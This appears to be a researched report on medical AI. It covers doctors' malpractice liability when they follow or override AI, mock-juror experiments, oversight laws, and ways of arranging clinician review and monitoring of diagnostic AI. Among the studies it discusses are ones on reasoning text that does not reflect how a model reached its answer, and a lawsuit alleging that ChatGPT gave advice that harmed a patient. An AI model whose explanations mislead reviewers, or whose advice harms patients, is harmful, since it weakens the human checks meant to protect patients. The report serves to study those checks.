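The table shows roughly what a doctor's legal position is today, and what it would be if courts came to treat using AI as the standard of care.

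| What happens | Today | If AI becomes the standard |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right and she follows it | Usually no injury, so no claim | The same |
| AI is wrong and she follows it | Liable if a competent doctor would have caught the error | Better protected, unless the error was obvious |
| AI is right and she overrides it | Liable if a competent doctor would have decided differently | More exposed, because she departed from the standard |
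| AI is wrong and she overrides it | Usually no injury, so no claim | The same |

Most legal experts today still hold a doctor responsible when she follows wrong advice from an AI, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. They regard AI as a tool, so they see acting carelessly on its advice as similar to misreading a test. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* describes a 2018 notification in which Japan's health ministry took the same view and gave the physician final responsibility for the diagnosis.

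When the doctor overrides the software's correct advice, the court should compare her with other competent doctors, not with the software. If many of them would have sent the patient home, the doctor has a defence. But the patient's lawyer will probably show the jury that the software recommended keeping her in hospital.

An early analysis of eight scenarios, reported in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, concluded that doctors would be liable only if they departed from the standard of care and an injury followed. The "safest" way for doctors to use AI was therefore to confirm what they already planned to do. This may be good legal advice, but it makes for poor medicine because patients would never benefit when the AI's recommendation is better than the doctor's plan.

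If AI became the standard of care, a doctor would take a legal risk by failing to consult it or by overruling it. Overruling it correctly would bring her no legal benefit, since a patient who recovers has no reason to sue. Froomkin and colleagues think few doctors would dare to overrule it except in the most obvious cases.

Berz argues that better statistics alone would not oblige a doctor to defer to AI. In her view, the legal test is what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on. She holds that a doctor has a duty to use or follow AI only when an institution has endorsed the tool and the doctor has enough information to judge its output for the particular patient. She also warns that a better average can hide worse results for a minority. Froomkin and colleagues raise the same problem, noting that a patient whom AI misdiagnosed could argue that he belonged to a group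 for whom a human would have done better.

Endorsement might work much as clinical guidelines do now. English judges treat guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence as strong evidence of reasonable practice and expect a doctor who departs from one to explain why. A doctor who overrode an endorsed AI would need a reason she could state, such as the newer kidney test in the metformin case. She wouldn't be negligent just because the AI was right more often than she. Berz's account fits English law, where judges decide these cases with the help of medical opinion, but an American jury may be harder to persuade.

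### What mock jurors decide

Because there are few real verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, analysed answers from 1,356 American adults who read about a woman with ovarian cancer. Depending on the version, an AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

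In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans. They added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts and don't use juries for these cases. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers for decisions judged more reasonable.

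| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |

Americans favoured doctors who followed the AI in both 2020 and 2023, but much less strongly in 2023. In 2020, they rated a doctor 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whichever dose it was, and only 0.68 points higher if she gave the standard dose. In 2023 the differences were 0.42 and 0.29 points. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, German physicians rated it as highly as the standard one. If court experts think the same way, a German doctor who departs from standard care on an AI's advice may be safer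 from liability than many lawyers have assumed. However, these physicians came from four university hospitals and may not resemble the experts whom courts appoint.

These ratings aren't verdicts. All but one of the averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned towards thinking a reasonable doctor could have made nearly any of these decisions. They also didn't hear opposing experts, whereas a real jury would.

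Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain case, the radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but just over 56% of people sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, 50% when AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when AI had found it.

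Telling participants about the AI's mistakes helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, only a third of participants who learned how often its all-clear results were wrong sided with the patient. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people assume AI "gets everything perfect" until somebody tells them otherwise.

*How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) describes a later experiment with 282 people, in which the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Nearly 75% found against the radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. Only 53% did so when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's answer. This is close to the 56% in the earlier scenario without AI, so an independent first reading may remove most of the extra blame. But the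 patient suffered the same brain damage in both cases, so a hospital could adopt the extra reading and reduce its legal risk without making patients any safer.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in November that researchers had again found that doctors who disagree with AI face a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. This could add to defensive medicine by leading radiologists to order needless scans after false alarms. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote both radiology studies, points out that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of the follow-up, and that everyone shares the cost.

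### Whether liability could leave nobody to check the machine

Froomkin and colleagues argue that once AI is clearly better than doctors at a type of diagnosis, malpractice law will push hospitals to use it and discourage doctors from overruling it. They expect hospitals to pay at first for both the AI and the doctors who check it. To save money, hospitals will then give each doctor more cases to check, until the checks are too quick to catch subtle errors and insurers see little reason to pay for them. Froomkin and colleagues fear that students will avoid a specialty with few jobs, and that hardly anyone will be able to tell if the AI later goes wrong.

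The AI could also lose the information it needs to improve. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain illness recover on drug A and 80% would recover on drug B, but the AI gives drug A to all 10,000 patients. If doctors overrule it for 500 of them and give them drug B, about 400 recover instead of 350, and the records contain some evidence that B is better. If nobody overrules it, the records contain only the results for drug A. Froomkin and colleagues call reliance on one mechanised way of diagnosing a "diagnostic monoculture", and they consider the danger greater if AI also chooses the treatment.

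They reject several remedies. Excusing doctors who don't use AI would deprive patients of better diagnoses, as would a tax that discouraged its use. A narrower rule would excuse a doctor who overruled AI unless she was grossly negligent, but they expect doctors would then overrule it too often.

One proposal is to define the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a physician. A patient couldn't win just by showing that the doctor had departed from the AI's answer, but the doctor would still have to show that her decision was appropriate. Its proponents concede that this would be expensive, that some people might be unable to afford care as a result, and that courts would have to work out what "meaningful" means.

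If a doctor's review adds more errors than it removes, this remedy gives today's patients worse care so that later patients can benefit from better data and the specialty's survival. Froomkin and colleagues recognise this conflict, but nobody yet knows how large either effect would be.

Researchers can also get the information in other ways. A randomised trial of drugs A and B would be more reliable than doctors' scattered overrides, and researchers can find missed cancers by following up patients, as the MASAI team did. Both methods need experts to design them and interpret the results, but neither needs a doctor to review every case. The argument is therefore stronger for keeping some specialists than for keeping one in every decision. Froomkin and colleagues see some appeal in this, and discuss a small corps of radiologists, paid for by a tax on AI, who would monitor the systems and create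 new training data.

### The doctor as a crumple zone

A duty to review can make a doctor responsible for errors she had no real chance to catch. Froomkin and colleagues warn that an overloaded reviewer may become a "crumple zone", protecting the hospital and the developer the way the part of a car that collapses in a crash protects the people inside.

A doctor could face more lawsuits even when AI makes patients much safer. Suppose a radiologist reads 40 scans a day without AI and gets 5% of them wrong, which is two a day. Her hospital then has her approve an AI's readings of 600 scans a day, or one every 48 seconds for eight hours. The AI gets 1% wrong and she catches half of those errors, so three wrong readings a day go out under her name. That is one more than before, even though each patient's risk of a wrong reading has fallen from 5% to 0.5%.

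*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes a simple division of liability in which the developer is liable when an autonomous tool fails despite being used correctly, and the clinician is liable when the tool only assists. But a company could then shift liability to doctors by adding a button for them to approve the tool's output. A fairer test would be whether the doctor had the time and information to catch the error. A doctor who had both and didn't look at the scan is negligent, and it would be fair to hold her responsible.

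### Who could pay instead

The AMA wants others to bear more of the liability. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution proposed to the AMA's section for private practices, reproduces the AMA's existing policy. Under that policy, developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its failures, and anyone who requires doctors to use a tool must accept liability if the requirement prevents them from reducing a risk. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use AI as intended when it injures patients. The AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance.

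The rule about required tools is sensible, because whoever takes away a doctor's choice should answer for the result. The effect of the broader protection depends on what "as intended" means. If it includes careful review, the law would protect doctors from liability for faults they couldn't have found. If a quick click to approve is enough, doctors would have less reason to review the AI's work.

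Suing the developer is difficult. American law can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took every precaution, but Froomkin and colleagues note that courts might classify diagnostic AI as a service rather than a product. A court might also hesitate to call an unexpected answer a defect, since people use machine learning partly because it finds things its programmers didn't. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But the European Commission has withdrawn its proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for injured people to prove their case.

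An American lawsuit may test how far a developer is liable. Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in July over advice from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. He claims that ChatGPT advised him to stay at home and limit his movement when he had dizzy spells, and later told him that tenderness in his groin was probably not dangerous. The next day he went into hospital with a blood clot in his lungs. His doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused it. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care.

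The suit also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Entrepreneur's *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* says it is reportedly the first lawsuit to claim that a chatbot's health advice directly harmed someone who sought it. These are allegations, and even a verdict would reveal little about how the law treats doctors who follow or override AI, because no doctor was reviewing ChatGPT's answers. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study.

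A hospital controls many causes of error that a doctor can't. It chooses the software, can test it on its own patients and decides how many scans a radiologist must approve in a day. Employers usually answer for their employees' negligence, but Berz points out that software is not an employee. A court could instead hold the hospital liable for its own decisions, such as allowing 48 seconds per scan. It could also draw conclusions against a hospital that failed to keep a record of what the AI had recommended. But a hospital with all the liability might forbid its doctors to overrule the AI, especially if it knew the results of the jury experiments.

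No-fault compensation pays injured patients without deciding who was to blame. In New Zealand, a public scheme covers many injuries from medical treatment, and patients generally can't sue for compensation. A patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, which would help if nobody could explain the AI's answer. She still has to show that her treatment, not her illness, caused the injury, and that can be difficult when the mistake was a missed diagnosis. If a fund for AI injuries charged every developer the same, it would give them little reason to make their systems safer. Charges could rise with the harm each system caused, but then somebody would have to work out which system caused each injury.

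### What the law requires of a human

Some laws require a person to be involved before anything goes wrong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Another article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. AI medical devices generally count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale.

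These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. They were due to start in August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus entered into force in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. It doesn't require a doctor to approve each decision, so for some systems it may be enough for a doctor to monitor many patients and step in when needed. It also doesn't specify how many errors the doctor must catch. If a hospital trained a doctor and gave her a way to stop the system, but assigned her 600 scans a day, a regulator or court would have to decide whether her oversight was effective.

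Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers from denying, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary unless a licensed physician or another qualified health professional makes the decision. Insurers may still let software approve requests, which is reasonable because patients have more to fear from a wrong refusal than from a wrong approval. But the Act sets no minimum time for a review, so one physician could sign hundreds of refusals prepared by software. The Act also doesn't cover many employers' self-funded health plans, which federal law governs.

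Since August 2025, Illinois has allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and to draft treatment plans that they review and approve, but the AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapy with clients. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that isn't presented as therapy, so it might not cover a chatbot sold as a wellness companion, even if a user treats the chatbot as a therapist.

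Federal politicians may still override such laws. According to Tyroch's resolution, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate left it out of its version of the bill.

A licence also doesn't guarantee that its holder can still do the work without help. The AMA's stricter policy defines a "qualified human" as a licensed physician with the qualifications and training to provide the same service without AI. A radiologist who could no longer read a scan alone arguably wouldn't qualify, even with a valid licence. If legislators adopted that definition, hospitals would have a legal reason to test their doctors' unaided skills.

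## Working arrangements that keep the clinician deciding

Laws that require human oversight mostly leave hospitals to decide when the doctor sees the AI's answer, which cases she reviews, how long she has for each one, and what happens when she disagrees. Researchers have tested several arrangements, mostly on written cases or with actors.

### Asynchronous oversight

When AMIE questioned real patients in Boston, a doctor had to watch every conversation live. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a cheaper arrangement, in which a doctor reviews the case afterwards, when she has time. They call it asynchronous oversight. Their version of AMIE, called g-AMIE (for "guardrailed"), works in five steps:

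1. g-AMIE questions the patient by text until it can list some possible diagnoses, then asks more questions to narrow the list.
2. A separate AI program checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient.
3. g-AMIE summarises what the patient said and asks for corrections.
4. It writes a note for the doctor, with the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
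5. The doctor reads the note beside the full transcript, edits what she likes, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

This arrangement keeps the AI's diagnosis from reaching a patient before a doctor has approved it, and she doesn't have to be present for the conversation. It does little to reduce automation bias, because she reads the AI's diagnosis before forming her own, and the message she is asked to approve is already written.

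Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each scenario ran once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to take a history without giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and another group of physicians rated the results.

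| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the patient no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Raters judged the overall quality after review favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The reviewers' edits more often worsened g-AMIE's diagnoses than improved them, with 13 of the 60 scenarios getting worse and 4 getting better. The same reviewers improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and the other clinicians' in 10. The break-even formula predicts roughly this pattern when a reviewer moves from weaker to stronger work, although Vedadi and colleagues note that regression to the mean could partly explain it.

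The diagnosis scores don't measure everything the reviewers did. The reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had got wrong, and their edits tended to improve the follow-up advice. In one scenario, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so it considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. A reviewer can easily catch an error like that with the transcript alongside. But the raters thought the reviewer had made the right final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In most of the others, they thought the reviewer hadn't edited the message properly.

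Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. Most doctors don't normally consult by typing, so this comparison doesn't show how much time a clinic would save over ordinary visits. The reviewers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote longer notes than the clinicians did. In interviews, they said they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

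The study probably exaggerates g-AMIE's lead over the clinicians. Medical students learn to link their questions to a diagnosis as they go, but these clinicians had no training in taking a history without sharing their conclusions. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study. The patients were actors, so waiting harmed nobody, but a real patient with chest pain can't wait for a doctor to reach her note in a queue. A clinic would need a faster route for emergencies. Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, shortens the delay by giving a doctor 15 minutes to rate each reply, but the doctor has to be available during the conversation.

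### Who answers first

A hospital could make the doctor commit to an answer before she sees the AI's, to prevent anchoring, in which a person's judgement shifts towards the first answer she sees. *Who Goes First?* (2022) describes an experiment in which radiologists saw the AI's findings either together with the X-ray or only after making a provisional reading. Those who saw both together agreed with the AI more, including when it was wrong. But those who read the X-ray first rarely changed their minds, so they also lost much of the benefit of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

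In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own on up to six written cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had built to work with doctors. Physicians who saw its opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82% after revising their answers. The gap could easily be chance, and the trial was designed to detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

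On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 16). That makes sense if the AI is better than the doctors, because being pulled towards its answers will mostly help them. The AI alone averaged 87%, and the physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw its opinion. Seeing it improved their diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and worsened them in 8%.

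The case for answering first should be stronger when the AI is unreliable. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with an AI whose accuracy they lowered in stages. Their 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and it was wrong on all of the last ten.

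Answering before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. In the last ten recordings, participants who answered first got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The first group's unaided answers had stayed about as accurate as before, so they must have given up right answers. Their confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the AI. Only 6 of the 48 participants reported that the AI had got worse before the researchers asked about changes, and only 18 had done so even after being asked.

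A real malfunction might be slower or subtler, and a doctor at the bedside would have more information than a recording provides. In the last stage, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, which may have confused people. Still, the experiment casts serious doubt on whether a rule about order would protect patients from a failing AI.

Answering first also gives the doctor practice, and her first answers give the hospital a running record of how well she does unaided. But it takes somewhat longer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who followed the instructions took about 12 minutes per case when they answered first and ten and a half when the AI did.

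The order also affects the AI. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group and found that the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen her answers, but in only 3% when it hadn't, even though they had told it to disregard what she wrote. Agreement from an AI that has seen her answers is therefore weak evidence that she is right. A hospital could avoid this by running the AI on the patient's record before the doctor enters her opinion, and hiding the result until she has committed to an answer. Neither could then influence the other's first answer, though Schlicker and colleagues' results suggest that the doctor might still abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

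### AI as a critic

A hospital can also reverse the roles by having the doctor make the plan and the AI check it for mistakes. In the interview study *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, participants worried about AI that demands constant attention, such as a tool that makes clinicians cross-check every area it highlights on a chest X-ray. They saw more promise in AI that checks human work in the background, and one wanted "just a hand to help spot the errors".

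Having the doctor make a plan and the AI check it suits people's abilities better than having the doctor watch for a machine's rare mistakes. The doctor has to think about the case to produce a plan, so she keeps practising that skill, and she already knows the patient when the AI flags a problem. If the AI misses something, the patient is usually no worse off than if the doctor had worked without it, unless she has become careless because she expects a warning.

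The Kenyan trial is the best test so far, since AI Consult commented on what clinical officers had already typed. The tool improved their notes but didn't clearly reduce treatment failures.

Everett and colleagues' system combined criticism with advice. It showed where the doctor and the AI agreed, and listed the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Ordinary GPT-4 had barely helped doctors in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same written cases, but doctors using this system gained 7 to 10 points. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to the system's design, because the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. However, about a third of the earlier participants were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% of the later ones. The later trial also can't separate the effect of the criticism from that of the AI's own list of diagnoses.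 The system was also unreliable, omitting the joint analysis in 10% of the cases where the doctor had answered first.

The main drawback of an AI critic is false alarms. Suppose a doctor makes 1,000 plans, of which 900 are sound, and the AI objects to 80% of the bad plans and 10% of the sound ones. She gets 170 objections, and 90 of them are wrong. She has far less to read than if she reviewed 1,000 AI plans, but she may learn to dismiss objections when more than half are mistaken.

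### Sending only some cases to a doctor

Doctors could spend longer on each case if they reviewed fewer. With selective referral, the AI acts autonomously on cases it classes as safe or certain and sends the rest to a clinician, who decides them.

Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions from community health workers in India. These workers have only several weeks' training and work under nurse-midwives. When ASHABot can't answer, it passes the question to the nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply, and the chatbot's knowledge base grows as a result.

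Review can help when a doctor sees only well-chosen cases, as the earlier example of 300 unusual patients showed. Suppose the same doctor works with an AI that makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and again corrects half of its errors and overrules 3% of its correct answers.

| What she reviews | Errors among those cases | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 50 | 25 | 28 or 29 |
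| 200 cases the AI refers well | 40 | 20 | About 5 |
| 200 cases chosen at random | 10 | 5 | About 6 |

With good referral, she reviews a fifth of the cases and removes about 15 errors overall. She may also find it easier to stay alert when one answer in five is wrong instead of one in twenty. If the AI refers no better than chance, her work achieves nothing. Even with good referral, ten errors remain in the 800 cases that no doctor sees.

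This arrangement therefore depends on how well the AI picks the cases. Utah's prescription software missed about a quarter of the requests that doctors thought needed attention, and the doubts that language models express are a poor guide to their errors. Hospitals can partly reduce this problem with rules that don't rely on the AI's confidence. Mo, for example, excludes high-risk conversations. Developers can also train the AI with the doctor's abilities in mind. Wilder and colleagues, whose work Everett and colleagues describe, did this with software that looks for breast cancer in lymph nodes. They trained it to be most effective where pathologists were weakest and to learn when to ask for a pathologist's opinion.

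MASAI provides the best clinical evidence for sorting cases, but it used a cautious version in which a radiologist still read every scan. Selective referral also deprives doctors of the ordinary cases from which they learn what normal looks like.

### Explanations

Language models built for reasoning generate intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, accept that this can make answers more accurate. But the text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and users often see only a summary of it, so AI explanations may help doctors catch fewer errors than many people hope.

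Lack and colleagues argue that showing step-by-step reasoning makes software look like a careful thinker, and therefore suitable to defer to. They cite research in which an explanation could increase trust even when its content was random. They want to discourage people from asking models to give users reasons at all.

Their argument is mostly theoretical, but it fits the dermatology study, in which sources that seemed to support the AI's answer led physicians to accept bad advice as well as good. Knowing about the danger may not be enough to avoid it. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice given to some of them, and those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

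Banning the AI from giving any reasons would go too far, because some reasons give a doctor something to check. If the AI advises against metformin "because the kidney test on 3 March was abnormal", she can open the result and look for a newer one, but she can't check a statement that it "carefully weighed the risks". In the g-AMIE study, reviewers often deleted the AI's justification for its diagnoses to shorten the note, but they used the interface, with its full transcript, to correct factual mistakes. Vedadi and colleagues didn't test the interface without the transcript, so they can't show how much the transcript helped. A link to the evidence wouldn't reveal a missing test or a question that the AI never asked.

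### What a reviewer needs

*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024), on the PSNet site run by the American government agency AHRQ, summarises a JAMA commentary by Wachter, Adler-Milstein and Redelmeier. They argue that human watchfulness is an unreliable way to make AI safe, and suggest designing systems that help clinicians stay vigilant. An AHRQ issue brief describes a "vigilance decrement", in which clinicians may grow less watchful if an AI rarely errs, and miss the few errors it makes.

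Even an alert doctor may find it hard to disagree with the AI, as the earlier doctor with twelve people waiting did. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a specialist who judges a thyroid lump harmless when the AI flags it as probable cancer. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026) quotes an article by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who write that such pressures often reduce human review to "cursory approvals".

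Duke Health's *Comment* lists four conditions that van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen propose for meaningful oversight. The reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. They want hospitals to plan for these conditions from a system's purchase to its retirement.

#### Time and volume

A hospital can give reviewers enough time only if it limits how many cases they review. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, which concerns AI that writes clinical notes, says that clinicians have a finite "verification budget" and stop finding the tool worthwhile once checking takes more effort than they can spare. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) quotes the business professor Christopher Myers, who warns that AI meant to help physicians could place an "almost superhuman" burden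 on them.

The g-AMIE result gives a rough idea of how long careful review takes. If a text consultation takes 20 minutes and a review takes 40% less, a doctor can review 30 cases in six hours instead of conducting 18 consultations. But if a manager schedules 100 reviews in those six hours, the doctor has less than four minutes for each, and nobody has tested whether review at that speed catches errors.

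Hospitals should therefore time reviews during a trial period and use the results to set the daily limit. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* similarly argues that evaluations of AI that writes notes should count the time and effort of reviewing and editing, as well as any extra work the notes create for other staff. Managers will be tempted to raise the limit because it will reduce the savings that led many hospitals to buy the software.

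The reviewer also needs a job she can do. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, describes Price's proposal that hospitals and regulators give clinicians clear, limited roles, with training and continued monitoring. For example, a hospital could ask a doctor to check the patient's medicines, allergies and wishes, and leave measuring a tumour to software that the hospital tests in other ways. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to assess AI as a tool that can work without a clinician's constant oversight, especially where clinicians are scarce.

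#### Planted errors

A hospital could test whether doctors are checking an AI's answers carefully by planting errors among them and withdrawing each error before it affects a patient. If the AI is 99% accurate and a doctor reviews 50 cases a day, she encounters a real error about every other day. One planted error a day would triple the number she encounters, which might help keep her attentive.

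Planting errors would also measure the share a doctor catches, though slowly. If she caught 20 of 40 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The hospital should include omissions, for instance by deleting a necessary blood test from a plan, because doctors are least likely to notice these errors.

Schlicker and colleagues planted errors in advice to study doctors, and other researchers did the same with ChatGPT's advice. Neither group tested whether planting errors regularly keeps doctors alert. The practice takes up doctors' time, could make them distrust good advice, and would be dangerous if a planted error reached a patient.

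#### Comparing overrides with outcomes

A hospital can log each time a doctor overrules the AI and later check whether the doctor was right. In 10,000 decisions, the doctor from the earlier examples would overrule a 99% accurate AI 347 times and be right in 50 of them. If the log included only those 50 cases, her review would look valuable even though she was wrong in the other 297.

The log also contains no information about the 50 errors she accepted. To find those, the hospital has to check a sample of the cases in which she agreed with the AI, and a random sample of 500 would probably contain only two or three errors. It would do better to follow up every patient whose outcome it can learn easily, such as those who return with a heart attack.

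Some disagreements can't be settled this way. If a doctor overrules the AI and operates, nobody learns what would have happened without the operation. Doctors may also be reluctant to overrule the AI if they expect managers or lawyers to use the log against them, so a hospital should make clear that it keeps the log to test the arrangement, not to build a case against them.

#### Authority to stop the system

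A single doctor will struggle to notice that an AI has got worse. If its error rate rises from 1% to 5%, a doctor who reviews 100 cases a week encounters about five errors instead of one, and she may miss some of them. Across 20 such doctors, the weekly total rises from about 20 to 100, which a hospital could easily detect if it collected reports. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to share responsibility for monitoring.

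*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes that clinics decide in advance what would make them pause an AI, such as a serious error caused by the system or an error rate above a threshold. Staff would record each error and near miss with the software version, and clinicians and patients would have a set way to report problems. The article acknowledges that the evidence it examined doesn't show whether these measures reduce harm.

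A hospital can pause its AI only if it can keep treating patients without the AI. If the hospital has cut staff because the AI works faster, nobody will want to pause it, even if they have the authority.

Other guidance is more general. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a JAMA summit report that calls for developers, clinicians, regulators and patients to share responsibility throughout a tool's use, and for monitoring like that used for drugs. The AMA's *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role* calls for physicians to lead the design of new ways of working, but it doesn't set a maximum caseload or specify when to switch a system off.

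### If the AI were far better than the reviewer

| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous oversight | Advice that reaches patients without a doctor's approval | Shown to be workable with actors, but edits more often worsened the AI's diagnoses than improved them |
| Doctor answers first | Anchoring on the AI's answer, and loss of practice | Mixed: no clear gain in accuracy, and no protection when the AI failed |
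| AI as critic | The doctor's own mistakes and oversights | Moderate: better notes in a large trial with patients, but no clear effect on their health |
| Selective referral | Too many cases to review properly | Good for sorting mammograms, weak for other tasks |
| Explanations | Answers that a doctor can't check | Weak: they can make bad advice more persuasive |
| Limits on time and volume | Cursory approval | Plausible, but no direct test of a particular limit |
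| Planted errors | Falling attention | Useful for measuring attention, untested as a safeguard |
| Overrides compared with outcomes | Not knowing whether review helps | Sound as a way to measure review, untested as a way to reduce harm |
| Authority to stop the system | A failing AI that stays in use | Untested |

Several of these arrangements depend on the reviewer being able to recognise a wrong answer. If the AI were far better than she is, general review of its diagnoses would probably do more harm than it did in the g-AMIE study. Its explanations would be more convincing but no easier to judge. Planted errors would show whether she notices a gross mistake, such as another patient's test results, but perhaps nobody at the hospital could invent the subtle errors such an AI would make. Answering first would still give her practice, but she should then usually adopt the AI's answer.

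Selective referral would need a different rule if the AI were far better than the doctor. A case too hard for the AI is probably too hard for the doctor as well, so referring the most difficult cases would achieve little. The AI should instead refer cases in which the doctor can obtain information it lacks, for example by examining the patient's abdomen or asking why he stopped taking his tablets.

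Asynchronous oversight could continue in a similarly narrow form. The doctor would accept the AI's predictions, check that it had the right facts, and decide with the patient which risks were worth taking. She would still make a clinical decision and could answer for it, without having to correct reasoning she can't follow.

An AI that criticises a doctor's decisions would become more useful as it improved, because it would catch more mistakes and raise fewer false alarms. But whenever the doctor wrongly rejected its criticism, patients would do worse than if the AI had decided alone. A hospital that kept this arrangement would be accepting those errors so that a person still made the decisions.

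A hospital could also still compare outcomes and stop using a failing system, because it can count deaths and missed cancers without understanding the AI's reasoning. It would need a comparison, such as earlier results or patients treated in another way. These checks help a hospital decide whether to keep using the AI, but they don't put a clinician in charge of a particular patient's care.
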